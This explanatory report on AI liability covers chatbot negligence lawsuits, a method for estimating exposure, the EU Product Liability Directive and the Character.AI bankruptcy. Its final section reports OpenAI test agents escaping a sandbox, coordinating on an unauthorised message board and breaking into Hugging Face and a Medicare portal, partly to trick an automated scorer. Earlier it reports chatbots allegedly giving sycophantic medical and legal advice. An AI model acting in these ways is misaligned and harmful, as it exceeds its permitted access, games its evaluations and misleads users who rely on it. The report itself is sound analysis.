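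OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT. It said newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention, which may well be true but doesn't defend the version Wan used. OpenAI also says ChatGPT is no substitute for professional medical care.

Claims over a death like this usually rest on negligence and on product liability, which would treat ChatGPT as a defective product. A duty of care is easier for the parents to establish than for Walters or Moffatt, because the harm was physical. Causation may be harder to prove, because people with severe epilepsy can die suddenly even when they take their medication. The parents will have to show that the lower dose probably caused her death and that she wouldn't have reduced it without ChatGPT's encouragement.

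The allegation about her doctors could matter a great deal because a warning to consult a professional reduces risk only if the user follows it. The warning is much less effective if the same chatbot advises her to withhold information from that professional.

The parents might also cite research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users. Sen describes an experiment, published in *Science* in March 2026, in which 11 models endorsed the user's position 49% more often than people did. The study appeared after Wan's death, so it is poor evidence of what OpenAI knew beforehand. The parents might find better evidence in OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to withdraw a GPT-4o update because it had made the model too agreeable.

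A Florida pastor, Scott Winters, has brought a similar suit. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports his allegation that dangerous medical advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, made him delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). Because he survived, he can testify about why he waited.

### Elmfelt's suit over unpaid rent

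Klaus Elmfelt, a 60-year-old Dane, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in early November 2026. Proto Thema's *ChatGPT* recounts his allegations. His landlord wanted him to remove one of his two dogs, and he believed the landlord owed him money. ChatGPT allegedly told him that Danish law let him withhold rent, insisted that he could not legally be evicted, and drafted his letter to the landlord. He withheld rent for three months and was homeless by June. He slept outdoors beside a rented car with the dogs and lost many of his belongings.

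He also alleges that ChatGPT persuaded him they were developing dozens of AI applications worth billions of dollars, with an imaginary sales team negotiating the deals. He says he exchanged over 41,000 messages with two models in about eight months, spending at least 641 hours, or more than two and a half hours a day. He wants unspecified compensation and stronger safeguards against misleading personal advice. OpenAI hadn't responded to a request for comment.

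Elmfelt describes his reliance in unusual detail, because the alleged advice concerned his own tenancy and included the letter he sent. But he will have to explain why he didn't ask a Danish lawyer or tenants' association. He says that he sometimes questioned the business plans and that ChatGPT reassured him. Those exchanges could show how persuasive ChatGPT was, or that he had reason to doubt it before he stopped paying. If California's comparative-fault rule applies and a jury puts 60% of the blame on him, a $50,000 award would fall to $20,000.

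Much of his loss is financial, so he may also struggle to establish a duty of care. The court might decide that a Danish court should hear the case, since the home and the landlord are in Denmark and the relevant housing law is Danish.

### Disclaimers, reliance and knowledge of errors

| Dispute | Warning or chance to check | Reliance | Whose words? | Knowledge of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt (decided 2024) | A link to the correct policy didn't protect the airline | Reasonable | Air Canada's | The airline admitted "misleading words" only after the purchase |
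| Walters (decided 2025) | Repeated warnings helped OpenAI | None, because the reader didn't believe the answer | The judge compared OpenAI with a reasonable publisher | Knowing that some answers would be wrong wasn't negligence |
| German publishers (2026; Google plans to appeal) | Links to sources didn't protect Google | Not required; the concern was what the public might believe | Google's | Google had a specific complaint and didn't check it |
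| Wan (pending) | OpenAI says ChatGPT doesn't replace medical care | Alleged: she took less medication | Undecided | Undecided |
| Elmfelt (pending) | Undecided | Alleged: he stopped paying rent | Undecided | Undecided |

The decisions on disclaimers can be reconciled because they involved different audiences and different warnings. The judge in *Walters* considered one experienced user who had seen explicit warnings and didn't believe the answer. The Munich court considered the general public, and found that the overview itself gave no hint that it might be unreliable. A company that wants to rely on *Walters* should therefore make sure users see the warning and understand it before they act. Even then, the warning may do little to protect the person accused if the user believes the accusation anyway.

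No defendant in the three decided cases escaped liability by blaming the software. The courts disagreed more about how much care a company owes. The judge in OpenAI's case worried that liability for every mistake would make it impossible to operate a language model. The Munich court rejected a similar argument from Google, partly because Google had offered no evidence. The courts differed partly because Walters sought damages from OpenAI, for which he had to prove fault, whereas the publishers only wanted Google to stop.

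Knowing that a system sometimes makes mistakes is different from knowing about a particular mistake. The Munich court left open whether Google had to check its overviews before anyone complained, but it had no doubt that Google had a duty once someone did. A company that keeps giving the same answer after a documented complaint would have a weak defence in many courts.

### Section 230 and terms of service

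Section 230 is a 1996 American law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. Under it, a website can't be treated as the "publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content ...". If a customer posts a false review of a restaurant, the restaurant can sue the customer but usually not the review site.

The law defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing information. When a chatbot composes a sentence, its developer seems at least partly responsible for it. The developer could reply that the user wrote the prompt and other people wrote the training data. That argument is fairly strong when the chatbot accurately quotes somebody's review, but much weaker when it invents an embezzlement accusation. In a 2008 case about the flatmate-finding site Roommates.com, a federal appeals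 court asked whether the site had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. A developer probably meets that test if its model made up the falsehood.

OpenAI won *Walters* on grounds other than Section 230, so the case doesn't settle whether that law protects AI output. Section 230 is a US law and has no effect on the Canadian and German decisions. The European Union protects companies that merely store other people's content, but the Munich court held that Google couldn't use this protection for its own statements.

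Terms of service give companies limited protection. They are a contract, so they bind only people who agree to them. Walters and the German publishers sued over what ChatGPT and Google had told somebody else. Wan and Elmfelt presumably accepted OpenAI's terms as users, but courts may refuse to enforce a term that is hidden or unfair. In Britain, a business can't use its terms to exclude liability to consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence. California doesn't let companies contract out of responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury.

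Terms between businesses are usually easier to enforce, and they can leave a deployer with most of the cost. If an agency owes claimants $80,000 over its chatbot's answers, and its contract with the application developer caps recovery at the $10,000 it paid in fees, the agency must pay the other $70,000 itself.

### Estimating exposure

An organisation can estimate its yearly liability for ordinary mistakes by multiplying six figures:

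consequential answers × error rate × share relied on × chance of loss × size of loss × chance of liability

A consequential answer is one that, if wrong, could harm someone's health or make them lose money or a legal right. Suppose the benefits chatbot gives 200,000 such answers a year and 2% of them, or 4,000, are wrong. If claimants rely on 10% of the wrong answers, or 400, and 5% of those lead to a loss, 20 people lose money. At $4,000 each, they lose $80,000 in total. If the agency is liable for 30% of that, its expected cost is $24,000 a year.

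The claimants bear the other $56,000. It doesn't appear in the agency's accounts, but the agency may still be morally responsible for it. It also matters legally, because the Learned Hand formula counts the whole loss. A $30,000 precaution that prevented half of the $80,000 loss would reduce the agency's expected liability by only $12,000, so it would look like a waste of money to the agency. But skipping the precaution would be negligent under the formula, because the precaution would prevent $40,000 of harm, and that negligence would make the agency more likely to lose in court.

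The estimate leaves out legal costs, which can be larger than the compensation. If the agency pays for six of the 20 losses and spends $5,000 on lawyers for each, its legal costs are $30,000.

It also leaves out rare disasters. Suppose there is a 1-in-500 chance each year of a $10 million claim, perhaps because an answer contributes to somebody's death. The expected cost is $20,000 a year, less than for the ordinary mistakes. But an organisation with $1 million in reserves could easily pay $24,000 every year, whereas a single $10 million judgment would bankrupt it. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such claim is about 2%. If the risks are independent, a foundation that funds 50 similar organisations has roughly a 10% chance each year that at least one will face such a claim.

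Such an organisation should therefore consider the rare claim separately instead of adding $20,000 to its budget. It could stop the chatbot from answering the most dangerous questions, keep the service in a separate legal entity, or buy insurance, if the policy doesn't exclude AI.

### Correlated errors

A chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question, whereas a human adviser who misremembers a rule misleads only their own clients. Because a chatbot's mistakes are often related in this way, the number of people who lose money can vary more from year to year than it would if the mistakes were unrelated. If unrelated mistakes cost an average of 20 people money each year, the yearly number would usually be between about 11 and 29.

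Suppose the chatbot is almost always right, but about once in ten years a benefit rule changes and the chatbot gives the old answer 40,000 times before anybody notices. If the rates of reliance and loss and the size of each loss are the same as before, 200 people lose a total of $800,000. They can all use the same evidence, so the agency will probably win against all of them or lose to all of them. If the agency's chance of losing in court is still 30%, its expected cost is still $24,000 a year. But it now pays nothing in most years and has a 3% chance each year of an $800,000 bill.

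A company that supplies 40 agencies with the same chatbot and has promised to cover their losses faces a greater risk, because all 40 could claim at once. An unannounced change to the underlying language model could also lead to simultaneous claims against companies that have never dealt with each other. Deployers can limit the damage by retesting common questions after every model update or rule change, and by keeping records that let them contact everyone who received a particular wrong answer.

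### Where to obtain the figures

Most of the inputs can come from the organisation's own records, though some will be rough:

| Input | Example | Where to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential answers | 200,000 | A sample of conversations, sorted by what could happen if the answer were wrong |
| Error rate | 2% | Experts who check random answers without knowing what the developer expects |
| Share relied on | 10% | Follow-up surveys, or a comparison of answers with what users later did |
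| Chance of loss | 5% | Complaints, appeals and refunds, with an allowance for people who never complain |
| Size of loss | $4,000 | Past claims and the sums at stake in each type of question |
| Chance of liability | 30% | A lawyer's range for each country and type of harm |

The sample must be reasonably large. If experts check 500 answers and find 10 errors, the measured rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1% to 3.6%, which puts the agency's expected liability between roughly $13,000 and $43,000. Published error rates are a poor substitute because they depend on the questions asked. Schneier cites tests in which Google's AI Overviews were wrong about 10% of the time. Using that figure would raise the estimate to $120,000, but the benefits chatbot answers different kinds of questions.

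An estimate based on averages can also be far too low. Suppose 190,000 of the questions are easy, with a 1% error rate and $2,000 at stake in each, and the other 10,000 are hard, with a 21% error rate and $42,000 at stake in each. The averages are still 2% and $4,000. But estimating each group separately gives an expected liability of $138,000, nearly six times the original estimate, because errors are more common on the questions with more money at stake. An organisation should therefore make a separate estimate for each type of question.

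A chatbot operator's own records will contain little evidence about the 1-in-500 disaster. If experts check 3,000 answers and find no life-threatening mistake, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or 200 such mistakes a year for a chatbot that gives 200,000 answers. Claims against similar services and deliberate attempts to make the chatbot give dangerous advice are a better starting point for estimating the risk.

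### What to tell users and deployers

Business Law Today recommends that companies warn consumers of an AI tool's limitations and train it to give accurate results. The formula shows why a company needs to do more than publish a disclaimer. If small print that nobody reads halves the chance of liability, the agency's expected cost falls to $12,000, but claimants still lose $80,000. If a clear warning instead halves the number of people who rely on wrong answers, the agency's expected cost also falls to $12,000, and claimants' losses fall to $40,000.

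A useful warning appears next to the answer and concerns the decision the user is about to make. If a benefits claimant asks whether to report a temporary job, the chatbot could give the date staff last checked the rule, warn that a mistake could mean repaying benefits, and provide a phone number for someone who can confirm the answer. A general notice that AI can make mistakes is easy to ignore, especially for someone who has seen it often. For some questions, such as whether to stop taking a medicine, the chatbot should refer the user to a professional instead of suggesting a plan.

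Users and people the chatbot makes claims about need a way to report wrong answers. Someone at the company must read each report, check the answer against its sources and record what they did. Companies should avoid what Google did, which was to provide an email address for complaints and then reply that it couldn't process them. When a report proves correct, the company should also contact people who have already received the same answer, because correcting the chatbot doesn't help someone who has stopped paying rent because of its answer.

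An application developer owes its deployers more technical information, including error rates for each type of question, with the number of answers tested, the test date and the model version. It should also tell them which uses it hasn't tested, which mistakes it has found but not fixed, and how much notice they will get before the model changes. The contract should state who keeps the conversation records and who pays for which losses.

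A written error rate could become evidence against the company, particularly if the company does nothing about a 21% error rate on its riskiest questions. But the judge in *Walters* didn't treat knowledge of possible errors as negligence, and OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and warn users helped it win. If the company discloses the 21% rate to an agency that deploys its chatbot, and the agency lets the chatbot keep answering those questions, the agency can't easily claim that the resulting losses were unforeseeable.

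## The EU Product Liability Directive: AI software as a defective product

Mark Walters lost to OpenAI partly because he had no evidence of what a more careful company would have done. Strict product liability removes that obstacle, because a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. The European Union has had such a regime since 1985, but lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces it and covers software expressly. (It wouldn't have helped Walters, because it doesn't compensate for damage to reputation.)

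The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the 1985 rules continue only for products launched before that day, so neither regime would have covered a product launched on 9 December itself. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) fixed this by changing the date. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland explains in *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) that the two regimes will run side by side for some time.

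### Which products and which losses

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and whether or not the user pays. The software must be supplied as part of a commercial activity, which isn't limited to ordinary sales. The recitals (explanatory paragraphs) give the example of products made for a publicly funded service, so an app funded by a grant can still be covered.

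Information isn't a product under the directive, however, and this exclusion could matter a great deal for chatbots. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's developer could argue that its answers are information too, and a court will have to settle whether they are. The best reply to the developer is that the software composes each answer as it runs, and the directive's recitals both recognise harm that software causes "through its execution" and treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

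The directive lets people, but not companies, claim compensation for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work; and the loss of data not used for work. A family may have a claim if an AI agent deletes the only copies of its photographs, but would have to rely on privacy law if the agent leaked them.

The directive also covers losses that follow from an injury, such as missed wages. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, although national law may allow a claim for them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to AI agents and mentions JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses its agent causes. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault if a defect in the agent injures someone, but not if the defect only causes financial loss.

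### What makes software defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public can rightly expect. Courts consider its design and instructions, any foreseeable use or misuse, the needs of its intended users, and any ability to keep learning after release. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, as with a smoke alarm, courts also consider any failure to do so.

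Warnings don't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that AI can make mistakes would help a developer much less than OpenAI's warnings helped it against Walters. A developer also can't easily argue that nobody could have predicted what its model would do, because according to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

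### Who would be liable for a symptom checker?

Suppose a foundation gives a German non-profit €400,000 to build an app that asks patients about their symptoms and recommends what to do. The non-profit builds it on an American company's language model, and from March 2027 clinics pay a small fee to offer it to patients. One evening a woman tells the app she has abdominal pain, and it advises her to rest and see a doctor in the morning. Her appendix bursts overnight, and the injury costs her €40,000, including lost wages.

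| Party | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Non-profit | Liable as the manufacturer if the app was defective |
| Model company | Liable as a component manufacturer if the model was defective and made the app defective |
| Importer or authorised representative of the model | Liable alongside the model company, which is outside the EU |
| Clinic | As a distributor, liable only if nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request |
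| Foundation | Not liable merely for providing the money |

The clinic here can simply name the non-profit, but it would become a manufacturer itself if it presented the app as its own or substantially modified it. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training an AI on one's own data could be a substantial modification, so a clinic that trains the app on its patient records could take on a manufacturer's liability without expecting to.

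Commissioning or branding an app could make the foundation its manufacturer under the directive. The definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who "has a product designed or manufactured", which could cover a foundation that orders an app to its own specification. The foundation could still escape liability by proving that it didn't place the app on the market. Selling the app under the foundation's name would probably present the foundation as the manufacturer, but a "funded by" credit is unlikely to.

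The model company can defend itself by proving that the fault lay in the app's design. If the non-profit instructed the model to recommend hospital only to patients with a fever, the model may have done what the non-profit asked. The company could also argue that the public doesn't expect a general-purpose model to diagnose appendicitis, though that argument would be less convincing if the company had advertised the model to hospitals.

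### What the patient must prove

The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Her hospital records show the damage. A single wrong answer doesn't prove a defect, because the directive doesn't require perfection. If tests show that the app tells 12 in 100 people with appendicitis to wait, and nurses on a telephone line make that mistake with 4 in 100, she has strong evidence of a defect. If the figures are the other way round, she could lose even though the answer harmed her. But a court might expect more of the app than of a nurse, and the directive doesn't set a standard for comparing software with people.

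A court must presume a defect in three situations, unless the developer proves otherwise:

- The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.

The patient might be able to use the safety rules, since EU law treats most diagnostic software as a medical device. If the non-profit skipped the required assessment, a court could presume that the software was defective. Breaches of the AI Act may be less useful to her at first. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers have delayed a core part of the Act, and she can't rely on a breach of duties that don't apply yet.

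Once she establishes a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect. A burst appendix is a typical result of missing appendicitis. The non-profit could rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that her appendix had already burst when she opened the app.

A further presumption applies in technically or scientifically complex cases. If proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the model works. Suppose that among 100 similar patients who wait until morning, the appendix bursts in 50, and in 20 of those it would have burst even with treatment that evening. The chance that waiting caused hers to burst is 30 in 50, or 60%. That might not satisfy a German judge under the ordinary standard, which requires near-certainty, but it should be enough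 to make the link likely. If 30 of the 50 would have burst anyway, the chance falls to 40%, and the presumption probably won't help her.

### What the developer must produce

The patient can ask the court to order disclosure once she has sued and presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible. Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act* lists technical documentation, design records, test materials and monitoring data among the evidence a German court may order the developer to disclose. The developer may also have to compile documents that don't exist yet.

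For the symptom checker, the most useful evidence would be the patient's conversation, the model version and instructions in use that evening, test results on appendicitis cases, and reports of similar mistakes. A developer that keeps no record of which model answered creates a problem for itself, but the presumption for non-disclosure covers relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which may not include lost or unrecorded information. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

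Germany goes further than the directive by also letting courts order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and market regulators, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). The patient could therefore sue only the non-profit and still seek the model company's test results. The company could refuse to reveal trade secrets, and its refusal wouldn't create a presumption that the app was defective.

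### Defences, time limits and sharing the loss

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible while the product was under its control. What the company itself knew is irrelevant. This defence is unlikely to help the non-profit, because language models' medical mistakes are well known and the non-profit could have tested the app on past appendicitis cases. Member states can restrict the defence for some kinds of product. A manufacturer has a separate defence if complying with the law caused the defect.

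The patient has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Her right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

If the app and the model were both defective, the patient can recover the full €40,000 from either company. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law. If a court assigns 70% of the responsibility to the model company, a non-profit app maker that paid the patient could claim back €28,000, unless its contract with the model company caps the sum. Such a cap can't reduce what the patient receives, because the directive bars any contract term that limits liability to the injured person.

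A doctor's mistake that evening wouldn't reduce what a liable company owes her either, but her own carelessness could. If the app had told her to go to hospital should the pain get worse, and she ignored that advice for six hours, the court might award her less.

### Open source, updates and financial loss

If the non-profit releases the app as free and open-source software, outside any commercial activity, the directive doesn't apply to it. The non-profit would lose this exemption if it charged for the app or required personal data that it used for purposes such as advertising. A company that builds the free software into a paid product is liable for defects that come from the software. The patient might also sue the supplier of a commercial model that the free app uses, but she would have to show that the model itself was a defective product.

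This exemption doesn't automatically extend to open-weight models. The recitals describe free and open-source software as having source code that anyone can use, change and redistribute, but some developers publish only the weights, or restrict what people can do with them. A company that gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services might also be engaged in commercial activity.

A later model update could make the non-profit liable for a defect that didn't exist at launch. Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by proving that a defect arose after launch, but not if the defect comes from software under their control, including updates they agreed to let someone else supply. If the model company replaces the model and the new version misses more appendicitis cases, the non-profit is liable to patients for a change it may not have noticed. The release of a better model doesn't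 by itself prove that the old one was defective.

Updates also affect which rules apply. According to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, an app launched in November 2026 falls under the 1985 regime, but a substantial modification in 2027 could bring it under the new one. A small correction wouldn't do this, but adding drug-dose recommendations to a symptom checker might, if the developer hadn't foreseen the change in the original risk assessment and it created a new hazard.

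If the app wrongly tells a healthy woman to stay home from work for a month and she loses €3,000 in wages, she could not recover them under the directive, although the patient with the burst appendix could recover the same lost wages. The housing-benefit claimant with the $900 bill would have no product-liability claim either. She would need a different claim, such as negligent misrepresentation, which Moffatt used against Air Canada.

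### Indirect harm under the directive

The directive can apply to some outsiders, because an injured person doesn't have to be the product's user. It also lets national law compensate "indirect victims", meaning people who suffer because of someone else's injury, such as the patient's children if she had died. The term doesn't cover victims of second-order harm in general.

The man who lost his benefits adviser has no claim because he lost only money. He would also struggle to identify a defect if the chatbot's answers were correct. A colonoscopy patient whose doctor lost skill through using AI has a stronger case because a missed growth can lead to physical injury. She could argue that software lacks the safety she can expect if it foreseeably makes doctors worse at working without it. However, the one-in-three chance of causation in the Polish example probably wouldn't be enough to show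 that a causal link is likely.

The directive is less likely to cover third-order harm. If agencies copy one another and the profession of benefits adviser disappears, there may be no defect and no compensable damage. If a rival laboratory builds a dangerous model by distilling a safe one, the rival is the manufacturer of the new product, and the safe model's developer is unlikely to be liable merely because its model was useful to copy.

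### Which countries have adopted the rules

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By June, only Hungary had done so, and Mondaq counted ten others with published drafts: Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia, Lithuania, Croatia, the Netherlands, Denmark, Poland and Sweden. Germany published its law on 27 October.

If a member state misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, an injured person could have weaker rights, because a directive is addressed to governments and she generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can. She might also be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

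Countries can't adopt rules stricter or more lenient than the directive's unless it allows them, but they still have to fill in some details. *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), the Bundestag's summary of a hearing, reports that the German chamber of commerce warned that Germany's draft law could make products more expensive and wanted better protection for trade secrets. Consumer groups wanted people to be able to demand evidence before suing. The law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little need for that and doubted that Germany had the power to require disclosure from third parties. The Bundestag added the third-party rule anyway, and an expert review procedure to protect trade secrets. The directive's recitals seem to support its choice, because they list disclosure by third parties among the matters the directive doesn't regulate.

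### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence and other fault-based claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's carelessness led to the system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused her loss. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, amid wider concern about overregulation.

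Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for the proposed AI Liability Directive to be revived in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people expect the manufacturer to pay. The Product Liability Directive already covers AI that physically injures someone, so her comparison supports that directive better than it supports a new one. The stronger case for new rules is that the Product Liability Directive omits some losses. For example, a person whom a hiring tool rejects because of her ethnicity has not suffered an injury or property damage, and she may find it very hard to learn how the tool made its choice.

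The rules may also not cover damage that a model causes during an internal test, because a manufacturer can avoid product liability by proving that it hadn't placed the product on the market or put it into service. Van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed similar concerns, including how to assign responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system, with Brando Benifei, a Socialist member who supports renewed action.

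Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. This is a reasonable objection to more safety duties, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about compensation, because fines under the Act don't go to the people harmed. A more persuasive objection is that the 2022 proposal would have left much of the law as it was. National law would still have determined who owed a duty and whether financial loss counted, so the man who lost his adviser would have gained almost nothing.

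### American courts and the Character.AI cases

American states also have strict product liability, but they disagree about whether software is a product. Courts traditionally applied the term to tangible goods sold commercially. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), New Jersey had used a risk-scoring algorithm before releasing a man awaiting trial, who then murdered a woman's son. She sued the foundation that had developed the algorithm, among others. A federal appeals court rejected her product-liability claim because the algorithm was neither tangible nor distributed commercially, and its recommendations were more like information than a product.

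Judges have since looked more closely at what a plaintiff says is wrong with the software. In 2023 a federal judge in California considered social-media features one by one and let some product claims proceed, including those about parental controls. A state judge in Los Angeles rejected product-liability claims over the same platforms but allowed negligence claims.

The 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* took an approach similar to the federal judge's. It treated the Character.AI app as a product where the mother's claims concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in it. Because the EU directive excludes information, it too deals more easily with a missing safeguard than with a chatbot's words.

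In many American states, proving a design defect under strict liability can resemble proving negligence, because the plaintiff often has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The EU directive does not require this, although evidence of a safer design would still help the plaintiff.

*Garcia* settled in January 2026 before any appeals court had reviewed the ruling. The settlement was one of several with families who alleged that Character.AI had contributed to their children's suicide or self-harm. dpa-AFX's *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026) counts five settled cases. Other lawsuits continued, and CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a false licence number.

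Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October, as its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) confirms. It listed assets and liabilities of $50 million to $100 million each, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*, and was losing $8–9 million a month. The company blamed its operating costs as well as legal and regulatory trouble. It hopes to use the bankruptcy to resolve all the claims against it together.

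In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai named a new firm, Smirks and Pangs, as the winning bidder for its app and AI models. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* adds that Disney would pay another $20 million, mainly for a technology licence, and that both sales still needed a judge's approval. The two sales would raise $44.7 million in cash, less than the low end of the range the company gave for its liabilities. People with injury claims usually have to wait until secured lenders and bankruptcy costs have been paid, and a buyer can often take a bankrupt company's assets free of earlier claims.

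Disney had already hired 66 of the company's 86 employees and expected to pay them $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. That is about four times the cash from the two sales, and none of it goes to the people suing the company. Representatives of 41 states objected that the hiring had put other bidders at a disadvantage. The judge let the sale process continue but put off deciding whether to approve legal releases for Disney and the former employees.

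A victim in the EU could face the same problem, because the new directive doesn't require developers to carry liability insurance. If a liable company is insolvent, she can pursue any other company responsible for the defect, which might include a wealthier model developer. If nobody can pay, member states may set up compensation schemes but don't have to. Germany's consumer federation has proposed that, if future cases show a need, a fund be set up like the one that protects package travellers when a tour operator fails.

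## The 2026 Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions: when an AI agent harms outsiders

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the computer systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions, such as running programs or visiting websites, with little human supervision. The EU's new product liability rules would be of little use to victims like these, because the rules compensate people but not companies, and a manufacturer can avoid liability for a product it never released.

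The harm doesn't quite fit the definition of first-order harm, because the victims neither used the agents nor were the subject of a decision. But the agents' actions caused it directly, with no human decision in between like the benefits agency's decision to lay off staff.

### What the agents did

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how agents escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the website for sharing models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own programs on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate.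 They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

In June, during a different internal test, an agent was looking for figures on Australian medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent viewed unpublished aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records.

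| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare portal (Australian dates) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Victim found out | By 16 July, without knowing who was responsible | 11 September, when staff read OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI found out | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | By 12 August, in a review of past tests |
| OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
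| Public learned of the intrusion | 16 July | 24 September |
| Public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |

Most of the Medicare dates come from documents tabled in the Australian parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, didn't notice it for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

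### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributed the July attack partly to tasks that may have been impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and with more computing time some tried riskier methods. OpenAI also found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for reaching an answer in unintended ways. The agents had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

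*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that outside investigators found the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to find the answers, as a common account had it. The agents could already produce answers without solving the tasks properly, and they attacked so that they could trick the scorer into accepting those answers. OpenAI says its own version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had reached an answer, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

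Few people would have predicted that motive, but a company that tests hacking ability can foresee the kind of harm that followed.

OpenAI said its models had been trying to look up answers in the Medicare intrusion and "took actions we did not intend". It attributed the delay in telling the government to "validating and investigating the facts". Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the company's apology to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October. He said staff could now stop training if a model used the internet improperly, and that OpenAI would support a mandatory reporting law. The apology may not help a plaintiff much, because several Australian states don't let courts treat an apology as an admission of fault.

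### Investigations and the California lawsuit

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

State officials have been less forgiving. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation in August, and a coalition of attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition complained that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards. But OpenAI was testing the model internally, which matters for any claim that depends on a product reaching the market.

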